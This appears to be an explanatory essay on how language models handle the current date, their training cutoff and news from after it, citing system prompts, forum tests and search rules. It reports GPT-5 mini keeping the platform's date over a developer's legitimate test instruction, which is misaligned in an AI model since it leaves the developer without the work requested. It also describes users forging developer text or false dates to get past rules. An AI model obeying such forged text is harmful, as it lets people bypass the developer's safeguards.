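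The automatic date can also interfere with a developer's instructions. In the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer who needed a fixed date for a test told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gave that date. GPT-5 mini gave the real date, 12 February, with the explanation that it was following OpenAI's system message over the developer's instruction.

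Gemini 3 Pro reported 100 per cent confidence in the date the developer gave it, although that date was more than a year past the model's training cutoff. Yet the same model treated Kaufman's search results as simulated even when his prompt gave the correct date. A date line therefore settles what day it is, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will accept that day's news. In the experiments on verb tense, adding a date line often didn't change the tense the model used.

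### A cutoff and advice about later events

Anthropic's prompts also give the model a cutoff and instructions for handling anything after it. The November 2026 version of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) directs Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date. The comparison is helpful because such a person would expect to have missed things.

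Earlier versions included the same comparison but a different instruction about unverified claims. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) includes the February and April wording, and Anthropic used the newer wording for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

| Model and date of prompt | Cutoff in the prompt | Months since the cutoff | Instruction on later claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 February 2026 | Beginning of August 2025 | 6½ | "avoids agreeing with or denying" |
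| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | End of January 2026 | 2½ | "avoids agreeing with or denying" |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | End of June 2026 | 2 | "neither confirms nor denies" |
| Claude Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | End of May 2026 | 5 | "neither confirms nor denies" |

The two wordings mean nearly the same thing, and both apply only to claims that Claude can't check by searching. The Fable 5.1 prompt also tells Claude to point out any web address, figure or name that it can't verify, and to say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one.

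Anthropic has to choose which of two cutoff dates to put in the prompt. According to Anthropic's model table from April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 had reliable knowledge to August 2025 and training data to January 2026. The prompt gives only the August date, so Claude has to treat the last five months of its training data as unknown. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* shows a six-month gap for Sonnet 4.5, from January to July 2025. The earlier date seems the better choice, because a model trained on little data about a month may deny events that the data left out. However, a model given the earlier date may also deny knowing facts it did learn.

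A wrong cutoff date in the system prompt makes that problem much worse. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt as the source, and would not reliably state later facts. OpenAI's documentation lists the cutoff as 31 August 2025, fourteen months later. Another participant reproduced the behaviour, and a third had got news up to June 2025 from the model without a web search. Outsiders can't see the system prompt, so the evidence that it contains the wrong date is the model's own description, though its answers were consistent with this.

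The same explanation may cover a later complaint. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user suspected that OpenAI had secretly replaced GPT-5.5 with an older model, because the model gave June 2024 as its cutoff and, with browsing off, GPT-4o as the latest OpenAI model it could name. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so a new model that treated June 2024 as its cutoff could well have given the same answer.

Anthropic's prompt also tells Claude that earlier messages giving a different cutoff may still be accurate, because users can switch models partway through a conversation and another model may have written them.

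### News written into the prompt

Developers write a few facts that come up often into the model's instructions, because a general instruction to keep an open mind doesn't supply them.

The best-known example is the American presidency. According to Willison, the prompt for Claude 4.6 still stated that Donald Trump was president. Without that line, he writes, the model would deny it, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. If so, the model lacked the later information and also had a reason to mistake the true statement for a familiar falsehood. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

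Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did what they forbid. By that reasoning, the instruction in Opus 5's prompt not to deny the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models hints that Anthropic had seen such denials, or at least expected them.

Some of these facts aren't new. NEDA, an American charity, has closed its eating disorder helpline, and the Opus 5 prompt directs Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead. The same line was in the February 2026 prompt for Sonnet 4.6, three months before Opus 5's cutoff, so Opus 5's training data could have covered the closure. But the old helpline probably appears on far more web pages than the news that it closed, and a model could still refer someone in distress to it. This looks like the problem Hossain and colleagues found with former office-holders.

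Facts written into a prompt work well only for questions that someone at the company anticipated, and they need updating. On 30 October, Opus 5's prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models. Ten days later, Anthropic had to replace that entry with Fable 5.2.

### Rules for when to search

Search can supply news that isn't in the prompt, but only if the system runs a search. The denials of Maduro's capture probably occurred because the systems didn't search.

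elvec1o's capture shows that Anthropic had put a new section called "search_first" at the very top of Claude's behavioural instructions by April 2026. It doesn't appear in the prompts Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these are versions for some chats with web search turned off, and that the versions for chats with search on remain unpublished. The public therefore can't read the instructions that matter most for breaking news.

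The published Opus 4.7 prompt has two related rules. Claude should search again if the results were not relevant, and it should check for a suitable tool that is available but not yet loaded before telling a user that it lacks access to something.

OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 focuses more on when to stop searching. For ordinary questions, it proposes one broad search and another only in certain cases, such as when the results don't answer the question or a required fact or date is missing. This saves time and money, but an old page can appear to answer a question about the present. A biography of Maduro from 2025 would support the statement that he is president, and the model could stop there. Many of the wrong answers in the BBC test came from a source on the right topic with different details, so a rule for current events should also require the model to check the source's age.

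Google's template for Gemini 3 Flash includes a clause, reproduced in Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow*, that requires the model to follow the supplied date and year when writing search queries. This should stop the model from adding last year's date when it searches for the "latest" version of something. Tabbit advises developers to have their software fill in the year so that the reminder stays correct after New Year.

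On its help page, OpenAI recommends web and file search to developers and says these tools effectively give models "real-time awareness." That overstates their effect. A search rule gets more evidence into the context, but the model can still find the wrong page or, as in Kaufman's traces, mistake the right one for a simulation.

### Training a model to expect that time has passed

All these methods depend on text in the context. A developer could also use post-training to improve how the model behaves when that text is missing.

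Teaching a model a particular later year is possible but not very useful. Van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in a small model's fine-tuning conversations, and this changed the year it gave when asked. But a model trained to answer 2027 would be wrong in 2028. It would be better to teach the model that an unknown amount of time has passed since its training. The training conversations could have many different dates in the system prompt and include genuine later news, so that the model learns to treat such news as normal. Other conversations could have no date, and a good answer in those would estimate the date.

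Developers publish little about whether they train models on conversations that mention invented later events. Some of the surprising claims in that training data would need to turn out false, or the model would learn to believe all of them.

### Estimating the date without a clock

A model with no date in its context can still make a good guess at the date. Suppose its last clear memories are from January 2026. Coverage of the final months is usually thin, as Jia's tests suggested, so its data probably runs later than it seems. Allowing four months for that and six for testing and release, the model would enter service at the start of November 2026.

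People will then use it for a year or more. If they use it equally often throughout 18 months of service, the average question arrives nine months after release:

January 2026 + 4 months + 6 months + 9 months = August 2027

The model should therefore guess mid-2027, with an 80% chance that the true date falls between late December 2026 and early March 2028. Varying the first two figures by two months either way barely changes that range, because most of the uncertainty is about how long the model stays in service.

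| Months in service | Midpoint of service | Chance it is 2026 | Chance it is 2027 | Chance it is 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | January 2027 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 12 | May 2027 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 18 | August 2027 | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| 24 | November 2027 | 8% | 50% | 42% |

The year of the last data, 2026, is a poor guess for the current year in most of these cases. With 18 months of service, it is right one time in nine. A guess of January 2026 would be wrong by 19 months on average, compared with four and a half months for a guess of August 2027. The table includes a four-month row because some models leave service quickly, as GPT-5.1 did in ChatGPT. Use may also be heaviest soon after release, which would make the best guess somewhat earlier.

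Real dates give a similar result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose training data also ends in 2026, went on sale through Amazon's cloud on 8 September 2026. During its first year there, "2026" will be the right answer to "What year is it?" on fewer than a third of days.

A model shouldn't recite this calculation to everyone who asks the date. It can reply that it has no clock but that the year is probably 2027, and give just the year if the user insists on a single answer. It should drop the estimate as soon as better evidence appears. For example, a log file with entries from 14 February 2028 almost rules out an earlier date and suggests that the present is not much later.

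### Replying to a surprising claim

The same reasoning applies to news. To answer the question about Maduro well, a model without search would say that he was president when its training data ended. It would add that he may have been captured since then and that it can't check, then suggest a news site or turning on search. It could still help with the background, such as earlier relations between the two countries. It wouldn't need to speculate about how the user came to be confused.

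OpenAI gives similar advice. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm done by mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). The GPT-5.5 guide warns that absence of evidence "shouldn't automatically become a factual 'no.'" That warning concerns answers based on retrieved sources, but it describes the error behind the chatbots' denials equally well.

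Anthropic's "neither confirms nor denies" is safe but rather blunt, because it treats a routine change of minister and an alien landing alike. A calibrated reply would also indicate how likely the claim is. Take an office that changes hands once every four years on average. If changes are equally likely at any time, the chance that the holder has changed within 19 months is:

1 − e^(−19/48) ≈ 0.33

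So about a third of the names a model gives for such offices would be out of date by then. A user who reports a new office-holder is very probably right, and the model should say the change is plausible. It should doubt a report of an alien landing much more, but "I have no record of that" is still a better answer than "that didn't happen".

### The opposite risk

A model that believed every date or event it was given would be easy to exploit. Someone might falsely claim that a law has been repealed or a password policy changed, or paste in a forged announcement from the developer. Zhang and Stadie found that models may rely on an article when forecasting even if they call it fabricated when asked.

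Anthropic's prompts include some protection against false claims by users. They warn Claude that users can add text in tags and falsely present it as coming from Anthropic, and they advise caution with such text, especially if it pushes Claude to act against its values. The Fable 5.1 prompt allows Claude to reproduce song lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but Claude must rely on what it knows of a work's date "rather than the person's say-so", because users could otherwise easily get around the rule by giving a false early date.

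GPT-5 mini's answer in the forum test shows how the two aims conflict. A model should keep to the platform's date if a developer's instruction is an attempt to deceive it. In the forum test, however, the developer had a legitimate reason for the instruction, and GPT-5 mini spoiled the test by keeping to the real date. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more useful there. They weren't gullible to comply, since the developer had asked them to behave as though it were another day and hadn't claimed that it was.

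How much doubt is sensible depends on what the model is about to do. If p is the probability that a claim is true, acting on it is worthwhile when:

p × (benefit if it is true) > (1 − p) × (harm if it is false)

At p = 1/3, the benefit has to be more than twice the harm. Drafting a letter to a supposed new chief executive easily meets that standard, because the user can correct the name, but sending that person money does not. When a task depends on the exact date, such as refilling a prescription, the developer should have ordinary software check the clock rather than rely on the model.

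The model can often answer on the user's assumption and say that it is doing so, for instance by beginning "If the law has changed as you describe". This helps the user without asserting that the assumption is true.

### Programming access and coding agents

The protections described above are weakest outside the chat apps. Anthropic states that updates to its published prompts don't apply to the API, so a developer who calls Claude directly has to supply the date, the cutoff advice and any news. tanaikech (2025), in *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling*, found a similar difference at Google. One version of Gemini gave the date as Friday 6 June 2025, but through Google AI Studio and a Python program, the model replied that it had no clock and didn't know the date. Once tanaikech put the current time in the system instruction, the program used it correctly.

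A model does no harm by admitting ignorance. Coding agents can fail less visibly, because they write names and version numbers without anyone asking them what year it is. A model can mistake an unfamiliar new product name for a typo, as one user complained of Gemini 2, and a coding agent that does this may change the name to an older one.

Claude Opus 5 could easily have this problem. Its knowledge ends in May 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 came out that September. In the chat app, the system prompt gives the exact name that programs must use to call the newer model. Opus 5 doesn't get that prompt when a developer uses it through the API, so an agent running on it might replace the newer model's name with one from its training data. If that older model is still available, the program will run without an error, and the developer may not notice that it is calling the wrong model.

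Outdated libraries cause similar trouble. Google retired one of its packages for calling Gemini on 30 November 2025, ten months after Gemini 3's January cutoff, so Gemini 3's training data would contain many working examples of the old package. Developers deal with this by giving agents "skills", short files of instructions for a particular job. One such file, *google gemini api* from skills.sh, lists the retired package and its replacement and includes a warning that any code using the old one is out of date.

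Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time without skills but needed them to reach 90 per cent. The speaker credited the result without skills to a more recent cutoff and to fine-tuning. More text wasn't always better. Removing links to specifications of over 80,000 tokens each from one skill maintained or improved the results of nearly every model. The summary doesn't define success, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a few current facts in the context can help.

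The speaker also warned that skills go out of date, because the update tool he described gives no alert and runs only when somebody starts it. Tests are a useful further check, and OpenAI's guide recommends having coding agents run them after making changes. Tests will usually catch a call to a function that no longer exists, but are much less likely to catch the name of an older model that still works, so a developer who has asked for a particular model should check that line by hand.
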